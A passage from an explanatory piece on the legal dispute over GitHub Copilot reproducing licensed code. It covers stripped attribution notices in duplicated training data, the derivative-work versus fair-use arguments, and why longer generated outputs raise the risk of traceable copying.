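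Copies in the training data also make it harder for the developers to show who removed their notices. Suppose a company collects 100 repositories that contain the same function, and 60 of them already lack the author's notice. If a model later writes the function without the notice, the output doesn't show which copies the model learned from. The company could argue that other programmers had removed the notice. The developers could reply that the company still removed it from the other 40, or distributed the code knowing that the notice was missing. Records of the training data would help to resolve this.

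The wider dispute is whether license terms apply to what a model learns. DeVault argues that a model is a derivative work of its training code, meaning a new work based on an earlier one, and that the original licenses therefore apply to the model and the programs it writes. According to DeVault, Microsoft relies on fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Copilot's FAQ stated that the vast majority of its suggestions had never appeared before, and that users were responsible for the code they wrote with it.

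The 2021 study supports GitHub's point about frequency, at least for the early version of Copilot. But a low rate doesn't make a copied function lawful, and with more than a million users even rare copying can produce many cases. Butterick, one of the developers' lawyers, accepts in *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me* that completing single lines probably causes no license violations worth worrying about, but objects that GitHub doesn't market Copilot for that use alone. The length of the generated code matters more now that assistants have moved from finishing lines to writing whole programs, because longer outputs have more room for distinctive code that a court could trace to its author.
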